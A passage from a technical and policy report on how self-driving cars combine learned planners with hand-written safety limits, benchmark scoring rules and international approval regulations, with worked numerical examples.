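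Tesla leaves more to a single network. According to Fortune (2025), it replaced its hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and then, in September 2024, for motorways. The speaker profile for *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) describes the system as using only cameras, without radar, lidar or detailed maps. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, argues in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that the network can learn subtle value judgements, such as whether to drive round a puddle. If driving round it means using the oncoming lane, this is much the same choice as passing the delivery van. Tesla publishes little about whose driving it copies, what it rewards or which hand-written limits remain.

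NVIDIA publishes more of its system, and anyone can download its Alpamayo models. These are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce a written explanation and a path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, says that the models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out the two main training objectives. The language part learns to reproduce explanations, such as that the car should slow because a pedestrian is about to cross. The part that produces the path learns from recorded driving by a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded action, a, with random noise, ε:

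z = (1 − t)ε + t·a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network learns the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε. To plan a path, it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned directions. Different noise can lead to different paths, so one model can represent both waiting behind the van and passing it.

Reinforcement learning then rewards good explanations and paths that agree with them. In *Alpamayo-R1*, this raised the quality of the explanations by 45%, as judged by another large model, and the agreement between the explanations and the car's actions by 37%. In simulation, the full model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only a path.

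NVIDIA keeps most of the training data private. The latest model learned from about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations, while the public dataset has 1,700 hours and about 2,000 explanations that people have checked. In the car, NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a separate, conventional safety system, according to Converge Digest.

The British company Wayve also trains its driving system end to end. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wayve researchers as an example of the common view that recorded driving will play a key role in training. Wayve created LingoQA, a set of questions about driving videos. NVIDIA reports that its latest model ranks first on LingoQA. Good answers are evidence that a model understands a scene, but the model may still fail to act correctly, for example by not stopping the car when it can explain why it should.

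### Where the specification goes

Even when no hand-written rule covers how a car should treat a delivery van, people still influence its behaviour through the training examples they choose. Bansal and colleagues removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, and left out motorways because their network's input covered only 64 metres ahead. These were sensible engineering decisions, but they also left the network with fewer examples of waiting patiently, which is one lawful way to respond to the van.

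Whoever writes the labelling instructions also decides which reasons justify a manoeuvre, such as whether "the van is unloading" is a good enough reason to cross a solid line. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague explanations, such as telling the car to be cautious, and for superficial causes, such as sunny weather. NVIDIA's labels have to connect a specific decision to something visible at the time.

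A driving policy can also be trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of drives, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the policy's reward. The second network may misjudge rare events, as Helou and colleagues' learned models did with a collision involving a pedestrian, and the policy could then learn the same mistake.

Release tests are the last chance to enforce a standard before the software reaches the road. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to judge whether its cars are safe to deploy, and it releases a new version only after its safety process finds no "unreasonable risk". Someone must decide what counts as reasonable, as with the duty to drive with due care. Tesla described evaluation as its hardest challenge in a 2025 talk, according to Futunn, and has built a learned simulator to test its software in extreme scenes. If the simulator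 learned from the same recordings as the driving policy, it may be least accurate in the rare situations that most need testing.

### The case for learning and the case against

Learning works best where people can recognise good driving but struggle to write rules for it. The merging experiment is good evidence for this, because the cars learned to get through a blocked motorway from a reward that had no term for merging. The same policy learned to pass a vehicle that stopped unexpectedly and to move briefly into the oncoming lane to avoid a tailgater. The evidence on rare scenes is weaker, because Waymo's burning vehicle and Tesla's puddle are examples the companies chose themselves, and NVIDIA's improvements are mostly from simulation.

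Because the policy in the Tartu experiments had no stated requirement to inspect, Sisask and colleagues had to watch recordings of 117 violations to find out what it did at stop signs. It usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Publishing the reward would not have revealed this. The size of a penalty can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the same experiments, cars hit the edge of the road equally often once the penalty for doing so was above a quarter of its maximum.

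Written explanations such as Alpamayo's might make learned policies easier to inspect, but only if they affect the path the model produces. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests this by replacing a model's reasoning with different text and checking whether the path changes. If the path stays the same when "the pedestrian is crossing" becomes "the road is clear", an investigator should not treat the explanation as the reason for what the car did.

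Retraining can also make one behaviour worse while improving another, as ChauffeurNet's final version did with slow cars. Sisask and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained two kinds of network on the same reward. On one set of test routes, the newer design cut the rate of leaving the road from 3.28 to 0.72 but raised the rate of red-light violations from 1.18 to 2.20. A new network design is a bigger change than a routine update, and neither version was ready for the road. But the written reward was identical, so comparing the two specifications would not have revealed the increase in red-light violations.

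## Combining learned planners with hand-written limits

Many developers put hand-written limits around a learned planner so that its behaviour does not depend on training alone. They can use the limits to choose among the paths the planner proposes, block an unsafe path, or switch to a simpler planner. They can also apply the limits during training.

### Proposing, checking and scoring paths

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two planners each propose a path at every time step. FlowDrive is a learned planner with some hand-written post-processing, and PDM-Closed is entirely hand-written. The system rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps the same speed and direction. It then scores the remaining paths and follows the best one. If it rejects both paths, the car makes an emergency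 stop.

The score is a product:

S = collision × road × direction × progress gate × (5·progress + 7·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 14

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and "road" is the share of the path that stays on the drivable surface. A zero on any of the first four terms makes the whole score zero, much as a top-priority rule overrides the rest of a rulebook. More progress can make up for less comfort, and vice versa. The progress gate lowers the score of any path that covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the car's current speed.

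In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches the delivery van. If it stops behind the van, it covers a tenth of the expected distance, so the gate is 0.5. With full marks for time to collision and comfort, stopping scores 0.34. If the car pulls out, with 0.9 for progress, 0.8 for time to collision and full marks for comfort, the weighted average is 0.86. This is multiplied by the direction term, which is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against the traffic. If the term is 0.5, passing scores 0.43, which is higher than the score for stopping, so the car passes. If the term is 0, the car stops. The score has no term for lane markings, so crossing a solid line scores the same as crossing a broken one.

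Le Large and colleagues tested the system on 1,118 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The car caused 40 collisions without the collision check and 16 with it. Using two planners made almost no difference to safety, since with the same check, one planner alone caused 15 collisions and the other caused 17. Using both did improve the driving, because the hand-written planner had the better path in 28.8% of time steps and the learned one in 18.6%. Some of the safety gain may come from the emergency stop, which brakes about twice as hard as the one built into the original planners.

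The scorer can also be a network. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only system from the carmaker Xiaomi, proposes several paths and ranks them with a network trained to predict a hand-written score. The network doesn't need the exact positions that the formula requires. But it only estimates the score, so it can give a positive score to a path that the formula would score zero for breaking a rule.

### One path through an RSS check

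The *Mosaic* check acts only when it predicts a collision. An RSS check acts sooner because it allows for the car ahead braking hard at any moment. The steps below use the same response time, acceleration and braking values as the first worked example of RSS.

1. Perception reports a car 60 metres ahead in the same lane, with both cars at 20 metres per second. The required distance is 56.5 metres, so the gap is safe.
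2. The learned planner proposes to close up by accelerating at 1 m/s² for two seconds.
3. The check works out the gap along that path, assuming that the car ahead holds its speed. After two seconds the gap would be 58 metres, but the required distance would be 70 metres because the driverless car would be going faster. The path becomes unsafe after about half a second.
4. The check rejects the path. The planner's next proposal, a steady 20 metres per second, passes.
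5. Another car then pulls in 40 metres ahead, also at 20 metres per second. The gap is now too short, so within one second the driverless car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more.
6. After about two-thirds of a second of braking, the car has slowed to 17.4 metres per second. The required distance has fallen to about 41 metres, which matches the actual gap, and the learned planner takes over again.

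In step 5, the *Mosaic* check would do nothing, because two cars at the same speed are not going to collide within two seconds.

A path that is safe when a manoeuvre begins may not stay safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that runs a full check before the car commits to a recovery manoeuvre and narrower checks during it. The narrower checks can interrupt the manoeuvre if a hazard appears or the car gets stuck.

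*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) adds a different check for models that explain their driving in words, testing whether the path matches the model's description of the manoeuvre. This would catch a model that described waiting behind a van and then pulled out, but it would miss a dangerous manoeuvre that the model described accurately, such as pulling out in front of an oncoming car.

### When no proposed path is safe

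A fallback planner is a simpler program that takes over when the main planner cannot produce an acceptable plan. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested this arrangement in a simulator by making the learned layer unable to detect an obstacle in its lane. With only the learned layer driving, the car hit the obstacle in every run. When a separate safety layer was added, the car braked to a safe stop but did not finish its route. In further tests, the safety layer passed information about obstacles back to the planner, which could then plan a way round them, and the car completed the route in a significant share of runs.

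The car also needs a fallback that is available when it has to use it. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car follows a "hopeful" plan at each step only if it would still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users could do in the meantime. Otherwise it uses the fallback it found one step earlier. A car that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has one. A car behind the van could edge out to see round it, but only as far as it could still stop safely if another car appeared.

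The argument requires the software to calculate the whole area that other road users could reach, or to overestimate that area. In practice, the method counts only movements that traffic rules allow, because otherwise the autonomous car could hardly move, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases such as a cyclist riding on the wrong side of the road.

Emergency braking is the usual last resort, and it is often exempt from the checks that ordinary paths must pass, as it is in *Mosaic* and *AutoAgent0*. This is hard to avoid, since the car must do something when every checked path has failed. But the stop itself may be dangerous. In *Mosaic*, the car brakes in a straight line, so on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, braking from 15 metres per second would leave it about a metre outside the curve of its lane.

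*Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested fallbacks on a simulated motorway where the road suddenly turned to black ice. At 10 metres per second, every system with a single fixed fallback failed in at least 14% of trials. Changing lanes worked better than braking alone, but a fixed move to the left or right still failed in some trials. A system that simulated a library of fallbacks and took account of which lanes were free had no failures. However, a library requires engineers to write and test more manoeuvres, each of which may be unsuitable in some situations.

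### Limits built into training

Developers can also build the limits into the reward, so that the trained policy rarely proposes a bad path in the first place. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning with this reward for each time step:

r = (share of the route completed) × (penalty factors) − T

A penalty factor is 1 while the car complies and lower while it breaks a soft limit, such as the speed limit. A major violation, such as a collision, ends the drive, so the car earns no more points. T is a deduction of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

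The route is worth 100 points. A vehicle that runs a red light halfway loses the remaining 50 points plus 1, but one that does so with only one point left loses just 2. The deterrent is therefore much weaker near the destination, although the rule is the same throughout.

An older design, Roach, gave separate rewards for the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car kept earning points. Jaeger and colleagues found that cars trained this way sometimes sat through green lights to wait for the next red. Their reward removes that loophole because a stationary car completes none of its route.

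A reward can teach the policy to slow down early, whereas a runtime check can only respond to the path it is given. However, a reward cannot block a path while the vehicle is driving, as a runtime check can.

### What a check cannot see

A check that uses the same perception as the planner shares its mistakes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. The experiment used UniAD, an end-to-end research model, in a simulator that renders realistic camera images from real drives. Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts and replaced only its learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones in turn. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

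UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look does not show how many of those crashes came from perception, because it has no runs of these planners with perfect information for comparison.

Whether the hand-written planner did better depended on the type of hazard. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. When another car steered at the driverless one, the hand-written planner did no better than UniAD's because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the turn. A runtime check that relied on those forecasts would presumably have approved the same paths.

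Giving the safety layer its own perception can help, as in the blinded-planner test. Waymo calls its validation layer separate and independent, but also says that the decoder that generates the car's path generates signals for validating it. If an object is missing from the decoder's output, the validation layer could miss it too, unless the layer also has another source of information.

Perception systems can also detect objects that are not there, causing a check to brake unnecessarily. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is not useful. In the *Mosaic* tests, the emergency brake was on for only 0.12% of the time, about 20 seconds in four and a half hours of simulated driving. This figure does not separate needless stops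 from necessary ones.

### From the 2023 nuPlan result to the current scores

For years, researchers who built learned planners mostly compared them with other learned planners. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) added simple hand-written planners to the comparison in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They used nuPlan, which turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second simulations with perfect perception and a detailed map.

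The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration:

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here, a is the acceleration limit, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration decreases as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road, a slow car accelerates at almost a. If the gap falls to half the safety margin, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at more than 3a.

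Dauner and colleagues gave each planner two scores. The closed-loop score measures how well the car drives when the planner controls it. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the one the human driver took.

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
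| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 92 | 84 |

The old formula beat PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed-loop driving. PDM-Closed did much better by running the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulating the 15 resulting paths and choosing the one with the highest score. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's, which gives the planner an advantage it would not have on a real street. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes.

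PDM-Hybrid scored well on both measures, and an early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition. But its learned part changed only the path beyond the next two seconds, which the simulated car's controller did not use, so the hybrid drove exactly like PDM-Closed. When Dauner and colleagues let the learned part adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58. Like the ChauffeurNet tests, the result is evidence against judging planners by how well they predict a human's path, but it did not show that learning had improved the driving.

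Reinforcement learning has since closed the gap. The next table adds interPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes to include rare situations such as roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. SPDM is a version of PDM-Closed that considers more varied paths.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 paths | Hand-written | 92.3 | 42.0 |
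| SPDM, 60 paths | Hand-written | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | |
| Apple's self-play policy | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | |
| Mosaic | Both | 94.18 | 54.1 |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning | 94.19 | 70.9 |

On ordinary nuPlan scenes, the best hybrid planner and the best learned planner tie, with scores a hundredth of a point apart. Scores differ much more on long-tail scenes. When *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced the interPlan benchmark, PDM-Closed had the highest score, but it was only 42%. In the scenes with crashed cars, Mosaic scored 29.8, although both of the planners it combines scored zero on their own.

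*TerraZero* does best without a hand-written planner on board. Its training simulator contained traffic cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, so the policy trained often on scenes that are rare on the road. This is a sensible way to train, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the policy would handle hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

Learned planners that copy human driving still do badly in some rare scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) built simulations of roadworks from dashcam videos. A hybrid planner scored highest in these simulations. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed drove very conservatively but beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points.

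All these planners received the true positions of other road users. Bench2Drive instead tests end-to-end systems using simulated camera images, on 220 short routes that each contain one dangerous situation. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model, which then reached a driving score of 86.8 and completed 69.5% of the routes successfully. On another benchmark, with routes of one to two kilometres, the same system scored 39.9 and succeeded on 25%. A similar model without reinforcement learning had scored 18.4 there and succeeded on none. On those longer routes, CaRL scored 64 with perfect perception. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it also knew in advance which dangerous situation was coming.

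### Benchmark scores are rules too

The benchmarks consist of hand-written rules with weights. NAVSIM, another test built on recorded driving, scores a four-second path, and *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12

*DriveZero* scores 95.3 on this test, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 for another system that proposes and ranks paths, and breaks down the human score. The humans got full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. *DriveZero* could therefore beat them only by making more progress, so its higher score is no evidence that it drives more safely.

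NAVSIM's second version adds rules on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also gives a planner full marks on any rule for which the human driver scored zero. On navhard, its set of safety-critical scenes, *DriveZero* scores 57.1 and *CLOVER* 48.3. The official scorer itself runs a hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, on each scene to get a reference path, according to *FlowR2A* (2026).

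Missing or badly written rules can change which planner looks best. Look's best planner came first among 16 planners in a simulator that does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does penalise this, it scored 81.6, while the simplest combination of methods scored 90.0. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long the car stood still (a correlation of 0.97). A measure based on distance cut the correlation to 0.06. The paper also found that the default test setup distorts navigation instructions by different amounts for different models, so their scores are not comparable.

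### What companies say they keep explicit

The table sets out what is known of the division between explicit limits and learning at four companies.

| Company | Explicit limits | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Safe distances, and the response when a gap becomes too short (RSS) | Driving policy |
| Waymo | Physical limits and traffic law, which a validation layer applies to every path | Prediction, path generation, and judgements of comfort and smooth progress |
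| NVIDIA with Mercedes-Benz | Guardrails in a separate, conventional safety system | Core driving, through an end-to-end system |
| Wayve | None in Axios's description | Everything from raw sensor data to steering commands |

The first three rows come from the companies' own posts. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA the conventional system runs in parallel with the end-to-end one, and it describes the new S-Class in similar terms. The Wayve row comes from a reporter's summary, which may leave out safety software that the company runs alongside its network.

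In the table, the handling of red lights is clearest for Waymo, whose partly learned validation layer covers traffic law. Waymo also uses a vision-language model to interpret a police officer's hand signals in context. The duty to obey the officer may be explicit, but the car has to learn what the gesture means. Mobileye also splits merging between an explicit rule and learned behaviour. RSS limits how small a gap the car may use, and the learned policy can choose when to go.

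Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar "at the scale that we operate". The *Mosaic* experiment supports the general point, since removing the check more than doubled the number of collisions. Outsiders would need a similar comparison for Waymo's cars, and a count of the unnecessary stops its layer caused, to judge how much that layer contributes.

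## What laws and approval rules spell out and what they leave open

Companies choose the limits in their own runtime checks and publish few of the numbers. Governments can set such limits publicly, but only some of their requirements are numerical, such as a minimum following distance in metres. Others specify a behaviour, such as stopping for a school bus; an outcome, such as avoiding unreasonable risk; or a process, such as keeping records of how the company manages safety.

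An engineer can copy a number from a law into a runtime check. If the law names a behaviour instead, the engineer must first define the terms, as the two teams found with Nevada's turn-signal rule. If the law sets only an outcome or a process, the company has to write most of the behaviour specification itself.

### Following distances and lane changes on motorways

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, has the most detailed numbers. UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It applies to Level 3 systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h.

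Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. For cars and vans, the gap rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the minimum distance is 26.7 metres. With the values in its first worked example, RSS would require about 44 metres at that speed. Most of the difference comes from the delay RSS assumes before the car responds. If the car responds in half a second and doesn't accelerate before then, RSS gives about 26 metres, almost the same as the regulation's minimum.

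Above 60 km/h, the regulation sets no following distance of its own and refers to the country's traffic rules. In Germany, those require a gap long enough for the car to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, so engineers again have to choose a reaction time and braking rates.

Unless national rules are more specific, the car may make an ordinary lane change only if a faster vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the required gap is about 43 metres. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the car must assume that one is just beyond their range and travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to 160 km/h.

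If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and stops, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 130 km/h takes nine seconds and 163 metres. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during this manoeuvre, so a car travelling at those speeds should not have to stop in the middle lane when it could reach the hard shoulder.

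The car has a general duty to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, which is almost the same as Mobileye's rule on evasive action. The car must also obey local traffic rules, but the regulation doesn't list them. The manufacturer uses a table on the approval form to declare the countries for which it has assessed the system against local law.

### One cut-in, and two model drivers

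Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a driver at 40 km/h moves into its lane. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes take effect, followed by braking at 6 m/s². The threshold here is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The gap is measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. The requirement applies only if the other driver also holds a steady speed and the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the gap is four metres, the car must still try to reduce the harm, but a collision would not break this requirement.

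For situations without a specific formula, the car must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". As guidance, an annex offers two models of such a person, called reference drivers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the models distinguish between crashes an automated car should prevent and crashes it could not.

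The first reference driver responds only by braking. This driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5.56 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision.

To compare this with the formula, suppose the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second and takes 0.7 seconds from that first noticeable drift to reach 30 centimetres over the line. The gap shrinks by about four metres in that time, and the reference driver avoids a crash only if at least six metres are then left. With five metres left, the reference driver would hit the other car but the automated car must not, so in this example the regulation requires more than its own model of a good driver could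 achieve.

The second reference driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model calculates a safe distance much as RSS does, using a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 6 m/s². It assumes the other car can brake at 7 m/s².

If the slower car cuts in 35 metres ahead, the second driver brakes at about 2.2 m/s², while the first does not brake because the collision is still more than two seconds away. At seven metres, the second driver brakes at about 5.6 m/s². A manufacturer may take guidance from either model, so the choice of reference driver can affect which crashes count as preventable.

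### Driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems and took effect in September 2024. It requires manufacturers to design the system so that any manoeuvre it starts by itself follows traffic rules, but the driver remains responsible throughout. If the system starts an illegal lane change, the driver is therefore responsible for stopping it.

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted another series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Norway had objected to an earlier draft because it allowed more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts, which could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The objection fits the FIA's warning about inattentive drivers.

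### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves without supervision within a set area, along a fixed route or in a car park. It covers more city driving than Regulation 157, so it includes numerical requirements for junctions and pedestrians.

For the same cut-in, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 0.71 seconds, or about 4.0 metres, which is slightly stricter than Regulation 157. If it carries standing or unbelted passengers, the threshold rises to 1.32 seconds, or 7.3 metres, because hard braking could injure them. The Commission settled this trade-off between the safety of people inside and outside the vehicle by choosing a braking rate of 2.4 m/s² instead of 6.

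When the vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, drivers with priority should not have to slow down. If dense traffic makes this impossible, the calculation assumes that they react after 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². A driver at 50 km/h would then need about 53 metres to stop. These values define how large a gap must be for the vehicle to use it, which Nevada's yielding rule did not specify.

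The EU text requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could meet this requirement and still hit a child at 30 km/h. RSS would have slowed the vehicle to 17 km/h beforehand if it was passing five metres from parked cars. The EU text also requires the vehicle to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but doesn't specify a speed.

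These numbers are defaults. A manufacturer can use different ones if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from vehicles in service. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service.

A footnote suggests a possible target of one death per ten million hours of operation. That is ten times stricter than the death rate for human drivers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, but a hundred times looser than the target they thought society would demand. By their arithmetic, showing that a vehicle meets the footnote's target would take about 300 million miles of driving, which is feasible for a large fleet.

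The Commission also settled two questions that would be handled in a rulebook by ranking the rules. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. It also must not put its passengers' lives above those of people outside.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) changed the EU's rules for cars that park themselves. It exempted them from the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, which still applies to other driverless vehicles. They may travel at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in their path, rather than only those above a time threshold, but the regulation lets the manufacturer choose the safety distance and the smallest person the system must detect.

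### The UN's global rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers only motorway-type roads, and writing similar formulas for every street would take a huge amount of work. In June 2026, the UN forum took a broader approach in two parallel texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is part of a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States and China, which do not belong to the 1958 treaty.

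The forum established the global technical regulation on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a consensus vote by 12 parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, with three abstentions. The regulation has no direct legal force in these jurisdictions. Under the 1998 treaty, parties that voted for it must put it through their own rule-making process, but they can still decide not to adopt it.

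Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The texts require an automated car to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Manufacturers show this mainly through a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. A Japanese delegate explained in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these processes than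 on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

A safety case can cover situations that no formula anticipates, which is its main advantage over the approach in Regulation 157. But two manufacturers using safety cases could gain approval with quite different following distances, and nobody could predict either distance from the regulation. Each country also still decides the content of its own traffic law.

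The forum's guidance does little to narrow this range. It describes the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral comparison, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that no method counts as better than the others. One company could therefore compare its car with a model of a driver, while another could use crash statistics.

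The definition of a road user is still under discussion. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Others pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. The working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

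### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, lets the British government authorise a car as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the car can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This makes legality a matter of probability, which suits learned policies because no test can show that one will never run a red light. But somebody still has to decide how many infractions are acceptable.

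The Statement of Safety Principles is meant to help with that decision. Under the Act, it must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five kinds of behaviour behind the draft: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports ten draft principles.

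The government published the draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The final statement must go before Parliament. It will guide authorisation and inform how officials judge the performance of cars already on the road, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

### Germany's answer to the blocked lane

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, the Act requires it to put itself into a minimal-risk state, suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and send the information the supervisor needs to decide. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

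In the delivery van example, the car would stop, propose crossing the solid line and wait for an answer, so a person rather than the software would decide whether to break the lower-ranked rule. The procedure is clear, but it becomes expensive if vans block lanes all day, and it works only when the car recognises that the manoeuvre would be illegal.

### China's list of driving tasks

China has favoured a longer list of named behaviours. In September 2025, it presented the UN forum with a method for testing whether automated cars obey traffic law. The method covers 12 core driving tasks and has 398 evaluation criteria, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Testers apply the criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads, and hold the car to the same traffic rules as human drivers. For comparison, Censi and colleagues expected about 200 rules to cover Massachusetts or Singapore.

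According to GlobalAutoRegs, Chinese delegates said that their national regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft but is more detailed. China's industry ministry had also published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance in September 2025. Detailed criteria make it easier to compare different companies' cars, but manufacturers may concentrate on the listed tasks.

### The United States: vehicles, defects and traffic law

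In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states regulate how people drive them. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need government approval before selling them. The standards do not specify how closely an automated car may follow another or when it must give way.

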